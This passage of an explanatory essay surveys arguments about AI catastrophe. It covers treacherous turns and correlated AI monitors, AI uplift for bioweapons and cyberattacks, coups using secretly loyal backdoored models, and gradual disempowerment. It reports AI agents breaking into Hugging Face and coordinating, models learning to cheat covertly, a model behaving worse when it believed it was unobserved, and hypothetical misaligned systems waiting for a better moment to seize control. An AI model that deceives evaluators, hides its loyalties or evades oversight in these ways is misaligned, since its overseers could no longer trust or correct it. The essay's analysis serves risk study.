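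where β is its intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the share of ideas that are productive. If one idea in ten is any good, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The smarter agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast, and it can never be more than 9 times as fast however rare good ideas become.

Each test also takes the same time however clever the agent is. In simulations, a test in physical research took 100 times as long as one in software, and even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in software. Compulsory approvals also cut the smarter agent's advantage in software from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

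The ceiling of 9 follows from how the model defines intelligence, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Both agents choose from the same list of ideas, so the smarter one can't think of an experiment that isn't on the list or find a way to learn more from each test. The point about time is stronger, and it counts against stories in which a superintelligence invents new weapons over a weekend. It counts much less against Irving's four skills, which need only a network connection. Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest in purely digital domains.

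If access matters as much as intelligence, an existing model could become able to overpower humanity. This could happen within a day if its developer connected it to a million more chips or gave it the power to approve its own requests. Testing the model's abilities before release would miss this.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

The most common objection to the single-attempt argument is that AI improves by degrees. Developers build many systems between a harmless chatbot and one that can conquer the world, see how each one fails, and apply what they learn to the next. *A non-review* grants that the argument would make sense if there were one threshold beyond which mistakes could not be corrected, but says that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest there is one.

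A commenter on the review replies that people can learn from failures before the threshold, but after it "failure kills the observer". The commenter adds that continuous progress from one side to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them". That much is correct, because however small the steps are, developers at some point have to use lessons from systems that could not overpower humanity to predict how one that could will behave.

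Small steps still help if misaligned systems try to seize control too early. For example, five successive generations of a system might have a 0%, 2%, 10%, 40% and 90% chance of winning a conflict with humanity. If a misaligned system of the second generation tries to seize control, it almost certainly fails, and people learn that it is misaligned while they are still in charge. If misaligned systems all wait for the fifth generation, people see four generations of good behaviour and then probably lose. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, so the disagreement is about whether a misaligned system would wait.

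A system that waits has better odds of overpowering humanity later. But if a third-generation system expects its developer to replace it within six months, and its successor is likely to have different aims, a 10% chance of success now may be the best it will ever get. It might instead try to influence how the developer trains the successor, which automated research would make easier.

Current systems don't seem patient. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no realistic chance of defeating anyone, and people caught them. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds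 It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, stress that the agents pressured one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

Whatever the agents' motives, the episode fits the objection better than it fits a strict treacherous turn, because the systems misbehaved while they were weak enough to stop and developers could study what happened. Correcting such behavior is harder. Christiano warns that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer who trains away every visible failure could end up with a model that no longer misbehaves or one that misbehaves only when nobody can see it, and the two would get similar test results.

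Developers may also have little time to study systems that are nearly as capable as people, if other abilities develop as quickly as AI's skill at the board game Go. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself, none of which is true of politics or war.

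Another objection is that no evidence could count against the single-attempt argument, since it treats bad behaviour in tests as alarming but good behaviour as no comfort. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three entrepreneurs, think the book needs far more evidence than it gives to support its title. The criticism is partly fair, but the argument can be tested. Researchers could try to predict from one generation's internal workings how the next will behave in unfamiliar situations. If they were right ten times in a row, the eleventh prediction would deserve more trust, even if it concerned the first system able to overpower humanity. Lawfare's review of the book treats three questions as open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned system would succeed.

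### Would one system face humanity alone?

Several companies would probably have AI systems of similar ability, and governments would have their own. A misaligned system would then have to defeat people who had almost equally capable AI on their side. The single-attempt argument is easiest to picture without these other systems, as one superintelligence against eight billion people.

Irving draws an analogy to Lyndon Johnson, who could decide when to call a vote as Senate majority leader. Johnson watched senators come and go from the chamber and called the vote when his side had enough votes in the room. He got away with this because no opponent was equally skilled. An opponent who was could have exposed the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Irving hopes that AI systems trained to expose one another's tricks could provide this kind of balance.

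The hope that AI monitors will catch an attempted takeover depends on their not failing together. Suppose ten monitors each have a 10% chance of missing an attempt. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same attempts, the chance is still 10%. Companies have good commercial reasons to run many copies of one model, and even rival companies use similar training methods.

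The systems might also work together, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Christiano and Wiblin describe how billions of AI agents might soon outperform the best people at almost everything. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm of them could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as next year. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

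Having many AI systems could make a takeover much harder, or the systems could carry one out together. Developers also have to watch for dangerous groups of models. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but a model that poses little danger alone could become part of a group able to overpower humanity.

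## When AI gives a few people the means to kill or rule many

An AI system that does exactly what its users ask can still help cause a catastrophe, because some users want one. Some people worry most about the moment when AI lets a small group make a weapon that could kill millions. Others worry most about the moment when it lets a leader seize power without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or engineers. Neither danger requires a misaligned system, and better methods of making AI obedient could increase both, since terrorists and would-be dictators also prefer AI that follows instructions.

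### Willing people who lack the skill

Amodei makes the case for worrying about weapons in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems do what people want and that anyone can rent one with a genius's abilities. Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose.

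There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of the attackers Amodei lists used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability. He fears AI could give this ability to an angry person of average skill by guiding them for weeks or months and fixing their mistakes, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer.

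How much difference this makes depends on how many more people become capable. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world would carry out such an attack if they could, and that one in 10,000 of them has the skill. These numbers are invented:

| Effect of AI | Expected number of willing and able attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Makes each person 1.4 times as likely to be able | 0.14 |
| Raises the share who are able to one in 100 | 10 |

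Amodei worries about something like the bottom row. Even if an AI system helps a little with each step of a project, nearly everyone may still be unable to finish it.

Amodei thinks an attack could kill millions, and more capable AI systems might make even worse ones possible. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Existing life might be unable to break these organisms down, so in the worst case they could crowd out everything else. The scientists thought mirror bacteria might be feasible within one to a few decades, and Amodei worries that a system far more capable than today's could shorten that timeline.

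### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether AI gives beginners laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The five tasks stood in for parts of the process of making a virus, using harmless materials. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, but had to succeed at growing cells before trying the virus-production task. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

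The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Both groups did much worse than expected:

| Share completing the core sequence | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and people with strong forecasting records | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have erased nearly all of the difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

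They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI makes a beginner about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. Other results also suggest that it helped a bit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

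A 1.42-fold gain at each step of a project doesn't simply multiply, because the same capable people tend to succeed at one step after another. Multiplying it across five steps would imply that the whole project became almost six times as likely to succeed (1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8). For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is only 1.32, also with a wide interval.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. If they had, most of the AI group would have finished. The companies' filters against dangerous answers were off, so they don't explain the failure. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers on one of the harder tasks, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

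This result is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Participants worked four hours a day and weren't allowed to work on the subject at home, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process, so a real project would be harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

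The models are also more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a hint of what has changed since. It reports that the best score on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Furniture assembly is very different from virology, but both involve spotting mistakes in work done by hand, and beginners in the trial seem to have lacked help with that.

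### What the developers believe

Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025 sound more alarming than the trial. Amodei says they suggested AI might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company responded by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. By January 2026, he thought models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

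These claims are at least partly compatible with the trial. A doubling lies well inside the trial's interval for a typical task, though a tripling lies just outside it. The claims and the trial also rest on different measurements. Hong and colleagues point out that most earlier public studies tested whether AI helped people find information or write a plan. A person can write a much better plan with AI's help and still fail in the lab, for example by accidentally killing all the cells.

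Developers can test models without safeguards and before anyone else has seen them, so their judgements are more up to date than any published trial. But those judgements are about what precautions to take, and a company that isn't sure whether its model is dangerous has good reason to add safeguards anyway. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the added safeguards how likely an attack is.

Several critics said in 2023 that everything AI could tell an attacker was already on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true of certain key steps or much practical know-how. The critics then said that AI could not help an attacker through the whole process. He thinks this is becoming false, though the trial gives the critics some support, at least for the models of mid-2025.

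Others say that society can stop attackers in other ways, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Amodei supports this, but the United States doesn't require it. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the sequence of a deadly pandemic virus. If most suppliers refused such orders, AI help would be less useful to an attacker, so screening is one of the few measures that works regardless of how good the models are.

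The objection Amodei takes most seriously concerns motive. Most people who commit mass violence alone are disturbed and impulsive, and few would work patiently for months on a disease that might infect them first. Amodei agrees that this may protect people, and he thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes possible. But he doesn't want to rely on that, partly because organised terrorists do plan patiently, as the 9/11 hijackers did. If ten people were able and willing, and each had a 1% chance of acting in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% in the first year and 40% over five. The disagreement is about whether those ten people exist, which a laboratory trial can't settle.

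### Hacking tests

The evidence that AI can carry out computer attacks by itself is much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks, according to an AISI evaluation quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

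The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in only 3 of 10 attempts. This gap alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance almost one time in five. The second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement is real, a model can become more dangerous between releases, and a rule that requires testing only when a company announces a new model would miss this.

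An attacker could also do better than 60% by trying more than once. If the attempts are independent, three of them give about a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94). On a well-defended network, though, the first failure might set off an alarm and prevent a second attempt.

The main limitation of the tests is that the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The testers also told it to attack. The tests therefore can't show how often a model would succeed against a bank, or whether it would attack anyone unprompted. But real companies are vulnerable to such attacks too, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

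Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but little reason to worry less, because it means that two companies have models with these abilities.

Still, Amodei worries more about biology, because hacking is far less likely to kill people on that scale and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with it. AI has been shown to be good at hacking, but the best public evidence on whether it helps with biological attacks, which could kill millions, is a small trial with outdated models.

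### How much time would a restriction buy?

If a company finds that its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, it can filter the model's answers or refuse to release it. Anthropic already runs such filters, which for some models add close to 5% to the cost of answering users. But filters work only while people have to reach the model through the company's computers. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the numbers that make the model run. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. So for someone who relies on AI companies to stop attackers, the point of no return is the release of the first open model with the dangerous ability. People who check DNA orders or develop vaccines could still reduce the danger after that.

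Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, based on an index that combines many tests. The gap on this index is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months. If a company restricts a dangerous model in January, an equally capable open one might be available in May.

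This estimate could be wrong, partly because the lag differs by field. It was six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, according to Epoch AI, and nobody has published a comparable figure for hands-on help with biology. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. That would turn four months into nearly eight. According to the same comparison, tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

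The lag between closed and open models can also be measured only after open models catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a popular index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. Restricting access to abilities at level 51 would have delayed their public release by 3.4 months. Nobody could yet know how long a restriction at level 60 would delay release, because no open model had reached that score.

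The lag could also grow or shrink. Most of the strongest open models come from a handful of companies, many of them Chinese, which could stop publishing their best work or remove dangerous material from the training data. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be the exception, since dictators don't want terrorists to have them either. A thief who copied a closed model could eliminate the lag.

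The value of a four-month head start depends on how people use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. A few months can be very useful for that work, because engineers can repair flaws before attackers find them. In biology, four months would barely be enough to start building better air filtration or an early-warning system. Anyone who restricts a model for public safety should therefore know in advance what defenders will do in the meantime.

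### Ruling without helpers

Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about AI helping someone seize power than about AI helping a loner kill. Even the most repressive governments today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government and ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

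AI could remove this obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how. AXRP's interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how to stage a coup without AI. The comparison is useful because secrecy gets much harder as a plot grows. If each conspirator has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, a plot of 200 people has almost no chance of staying secret. With 20 people the chance is 36%, and with three it is 86%.

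Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for a leader to manage with so few people. The simplest is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to him. A president might first automate the offices that process intelligence, then the police drones, then much of the army. Each step could look like ordinary modernisation, and might be. But soldiers in many countries swear an oath to a constitution, while an AI system's loyalty depends on how somebody has set it up. By the end, nobody would be in a position to refuse an illegal order from the president.

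Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would take a long time, because armies would first have to buy the machines and trust them. Amodei notes that drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. He mainly fears that only a handful of people will have their "fingers on the button". Legislators can see military purchases coming, and while the army still consists mostly of people, they could insist that several officials approve any use of such weapons.

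Someone who helps to train an AI system could make it secretly loyal to him, which would be harder to detect. The system would work normally until he gave a signal or an opportunity arose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. The person responsible might not hold public office. If AI systems train their successors, he might have to instill the loyalty only once, because each generation could pass it to the next.

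A model with a hidden loyalty, like a misaligned one, may behave well during tests, which makes it hard for auditors to detect. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, and it became more misaligned. This suggests that auditors who can look inside a model may find things that ordinary tests miss. But the people at an AI company with the best access to a model's internal workings may be the ones who need auditing.

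The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few insiders might have systems that are superhuman at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking while the rest of the world has nothing comparable. They wouldn't need an army at first. A company's chief executive could use the systems to win contracts, discredit critics and find out which officials can be bribed, and attempt a coup only when he was confident of success. This could happen before the public knows the systems exist, because companies can use them internally first, and rapid progress would widen the insiders' advantage.

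This route probably needs the least change to existing institutions, but it requires the largest gap in ability between AI models. An insider whose model is four months ahead of everyone else's has a useful advantage, but hardly enough to overthrow a government, unless progress becomes so fast that four months makes an enormous difference.

### Would it work?

Researchers cannot study coups in laboratory trials. The argument combines the history of coups with guesses about future AI systems, so its critics mostly dispute particular steps in it.

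One objection is that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror, however good his AI. Amodei isn't sure. A country with vastly better AI might find its enemy's submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. It might also win through surveillance and propaganda, without giving its enemy a clear moment to fire. Nuclear deterrence also wouldn't help much against a coup at home, since no government can threaten its own capital with missiles.

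Another objection is that defenders will have AI too. Amodei accepts this, provided their AI is about as good as the attackers'. But a balance of power between countries doesn't protect the people within them. He imagines several powers that can't defeat one another, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each ruling a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter objects that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, because he can't easily use people to control it while it is taking over for him. He would be giving a possibly misaligned system the opportunity that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If the system gave the power back to him, that would be surprising evidence that alignment had worked.

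Anyone who is nearly certain that powerful AI will be misaligned should not expect many people to become dictators by using it, because the AI would keep the power for itself. The threat from human rulers is greatest if alignment goes fairly well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system able to run a coup would obey its owner, and that someone attempts one. The attempt is then equally likely to produce a dictator or a loss of control, and preventing it would prevent both. People who disagree completely about alignment can therefore agree that no small group should be able to attempt an AI coup.

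They may still disagree about which group to watch. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. He wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, partly by refusing to sell it advanced chips. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stress that a coup could happen in an established democracy and that the leaders of an AI company could organise it. A large American lead makes conquest by China less likely, but it also raises the risk that a small group of Americans will have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Amodei recognises this danger, and compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system that could turn on the body.

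### The conflict over access

The obvious way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists is to let few people use it. The obvious way to keep a few people from using it to seize power is to let many people use it. Most measures that change who has access therefore reduce one danger and increase the other:

| Measure | Mass killing by a small group | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest model inside the company | Harder, unless someone steals it | Easier for insiders |
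| Publish the model's weights | Easier | Harder, because others have the same abilities |
| Monitor what everyone does with AI | Harder | Easier for whoever controls the monitoring |
| Block weapons help for all users, including staff | Harder | Little effect, or slightly harder |
| Give courts, legislatures and rival companies supervised access | Slightly easier if access leaks | Harder |

The last two rows suggest a way to reduce the conflict. Hardly anyone needs help with biological weapons, so a company can withhold it from almost everybody, including its own executives. Many people need help with strategy, law or detecting fraud, and a parliament with such help is harder to outwit. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies share their strongest systems with several outside groups, forbid their models to help with coups, and audit those models for hidden loyalties. Amodei suggests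 that companies publicly promise not to let any single person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

The compromise has drawbacks. Useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones, and a model that can find weaknesses in a government's computers for its defenders can also find them for attackers. Each additional organisation with its own copy of a model is another place to steal it from. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

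Rules against helping with coups are also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim to be acting legally. An AI system that defers to neither side has to decide for itself which government is legitimate, and that is a great deal of power to give a machine. A system that obeys whichever side controls its servers offers no protection against a coup by that side.

The company could reduce the risk of theft by hosting the model itself and giving a parliament access over the internet. But then it could cut the parliament off during a coup. A contract would be of little use at that point, but access to a rival company's model might help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would help here too, as long as the suppliers don't share a model, a data centre or an owner.

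## When society comes to depend on AI by degrees

Some researchers think that the worst danger from AI builds up too slowly to have a date, unlike a takeover or a coup. They expect people to hand over one task or decision after another, because each handover makes sense by itself, until people no longer have much say in how the world runs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this as passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight without any AI system having to force them. If this is the main danger, how widely people use AI matters more than what the best system can do.

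### Christiano's two routes

Paul Christiano described two routes to such an outcome in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The first arises because machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that somebody can score quickly. A police force, for example, can easily count complaints but not unreported crimes. An AI system rewarded for reducing complaints may catch more burglars at first, but later it may reduce them further by discouraging people from complaining or by hiding the force's failures.

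For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to check the measures too, and that AI also pursues something easy to score. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which most people recognise that things have gone badly wrong.

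The second route involves AI systems that seek influence. Christiano admitted he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would behave well until they had more to gain by grabbing influence. That might happen when a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack caused some automated systems to fail, and those failures spread to others. If the army, the police and the power grid all ran on such systems, people might be unable to recover. People could also lose control quietly, with generals finding that their orders were no longer obeyed.

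The second route does end on a particular day, but that day's failures are fatal only because people have become so dependent on AI. Ten years earlier, the same failures might have been an expensive nuisance. Yudkowsky and Soares ask when a system will become able to defeat humanity. Christiano suggests that a system could gain that ability without improving at all, because people can no longer manage without it.

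### Why governments and markets have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a fuller case that doesn't require any AI system to seek influence. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The second is that neither economies nor governments work without human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where it wasn't true.

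In the United States, wages have stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people earn money. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. People might also stop training for a job years before AI could do it, which would make AI more likely to replace them.

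Falling wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped push states to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as troops in Moscow did in 1991. In the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, somebody deliberately removes this check on power. It can also disappear gradually, without anyone intending it. A finance ministry automates its offices to save money, a police force buys better surveillance to reduce crime, and eventually the government no longer needs much cooperation from the public.

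The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say in how they are governed.

Pensioners complicate the argument. Most no longer work, but democratic governments look after them, partly because they vote. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But workers also have reasons to support pensioners, since they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. It is unknown whether votes would protect a whole population that its government didn't need.

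The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems produced, recommended and consumed most of a culture, a destructive idea could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and with a little prompting even other companies' models behaved the same way. Sydney is weak evidence about a culture that could continue without people, because it did little harm and people spread the posts.

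### How one loss leads to another

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another in this way would shift the burden onto the government. Citizens would depend on the state for money instead of funding it, so they would lose the leverage of a strike while the state could threaten to stop their payments. If officials instead regulated AI-made media to protect the culture, they would gain power over what people can say to one another.

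Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could use the money to lobby for looser rules, and then replace more workers. Even without AI, the tobacco industry shaped laws and public attitudes for decades.

People who own shares could lose power too, not only people who live on wages. Christiano imagines investors whose AI advisers mislead them about how their money is used. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, though, so the example supports only the milder of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, relative disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have little control. In the other, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

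Nobody is in a position to approve or refuse society's growing dependence on AI as a whole, whereas a company's board could insist on signing off before an AI system trains its successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority, so it can lose control as local decisions, often rational ones, accumulate.

A gradual loss of control to AI could still happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate and an unusually grim one, but if it is right, there are only a few years to respond.

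### How fast do unused skills disappear?

To take work back from AI, people have to remember how to do it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how they might forget. Human skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning, at a speed set by α, and the second represents forgetting, at a speed set by β. The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents people's capacity to relearn a skill from almost nothing. In a second equation, delegation rises when AI is better than people at the work and when other people delegate.

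Recovery is slow because relearning takes existing skill as well as practice. A hospital can't train people to read scans, for example, if nobody there knows how. If everyone gives up AI (D = 0), people at half of full skill relearn at a rate of 0.51 × 0.5 × α, or 0.255α. At zero skill the rate is 0.01α, about 25 times slower. Decline has no such slow start, because disuse alone causes it and people lose skill fastest when they have the most.

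Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who could delegate work to AI systems of different abilities. K is the AI's ability as a fraction of a human expert's:

| AI ability (K) | Human skill in the long run (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

People's skill drops most sharply at about K = 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. Near this threshold, a slightly better AI system leaves people much less skilled because they delegate more and practise less. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox.

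Park and colleagues estimate K by comparing AI and human scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. Taken literally, the model implies that the world crossed the threshold years ago. But they treat these values of K as upper bounds, because a system can do better on tests than at real work.

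They also estimate what would happen if people had to do some of their work without AI. At K = 0.90, keeping 20% of tasks free of AI raises long-run skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. To get above 0.5, Park and colleagues' threshold for resilience, people would have to do 40% of tasks without AI. One AI-free day a week would therefore help, but even in this model it would not be enough to reach that threshold.

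Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting, but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The rates come from studies of people. In one, students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams without it than students who had practised without AI. In another, endoscopists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks became 21% less likely to detect precancerous growths when working without it. But each rate comes from a single measurement, and a curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one point.

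Park and colleagues also fitted the model to maths scores from 15 countries. The scores end in 2022 and the model linked them to internet use, so they provide little evidence about AI. Nobody has observed the sudden collapse.

The claim that recovery would take centuries after a decade of delegation is also shaky. In the paper's sensitivity test, recovery takes 78 units of time when ε is 0.01 and 28 when it is 0.25. Even the longer recovery would take centuries only if each unit lasted more than two years. Good manuals and apprenticeships could shorten the recovery by keeping ε high.

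People can also lose a skill without losing influence. Most drivers can't repair an engine, but they still decide where to go. They would be in trouble only if no mechanics were left. People might use the time they save to get better at another skill. Park and colleagues tested this and found that it helps only until AI becomes good at that skill too.

### What adoption figures measure

AI use is growing quickly from a fairly low level. Census Bureau data reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 24.6% of American businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The share is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over six surveys, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). Census figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable because the Bureau used to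 ask only about AI used to produce goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

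A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), addresses replacement more directly. It reports that 66% of firms using AI did so only to help people with their tasks, and that just 2% of firms made AI-related job cuts. This is far from an economy that doesn't need workers, and some researchers take slow adoption as a reason to worry less.

Adoption is a poor measure of AI's influence, however. A bakery that uses AI to write advertisements counts the same as an insurer that lets AI reject claims with no appeal. If every bakery in the country used AI this way, adoption would rise without anyone losing any power. If only five companies in the country used AI, adoption would be almost zero, but people might be unable to switch the AI off if those companies ran the power grid, the ports and the payment system.

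Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would be more informative but harder to collect. A manager who accepts every AI recommendation still signs the decisions, and she may not know how well she would decide alone.

### Is there time to correct a slow mistake?

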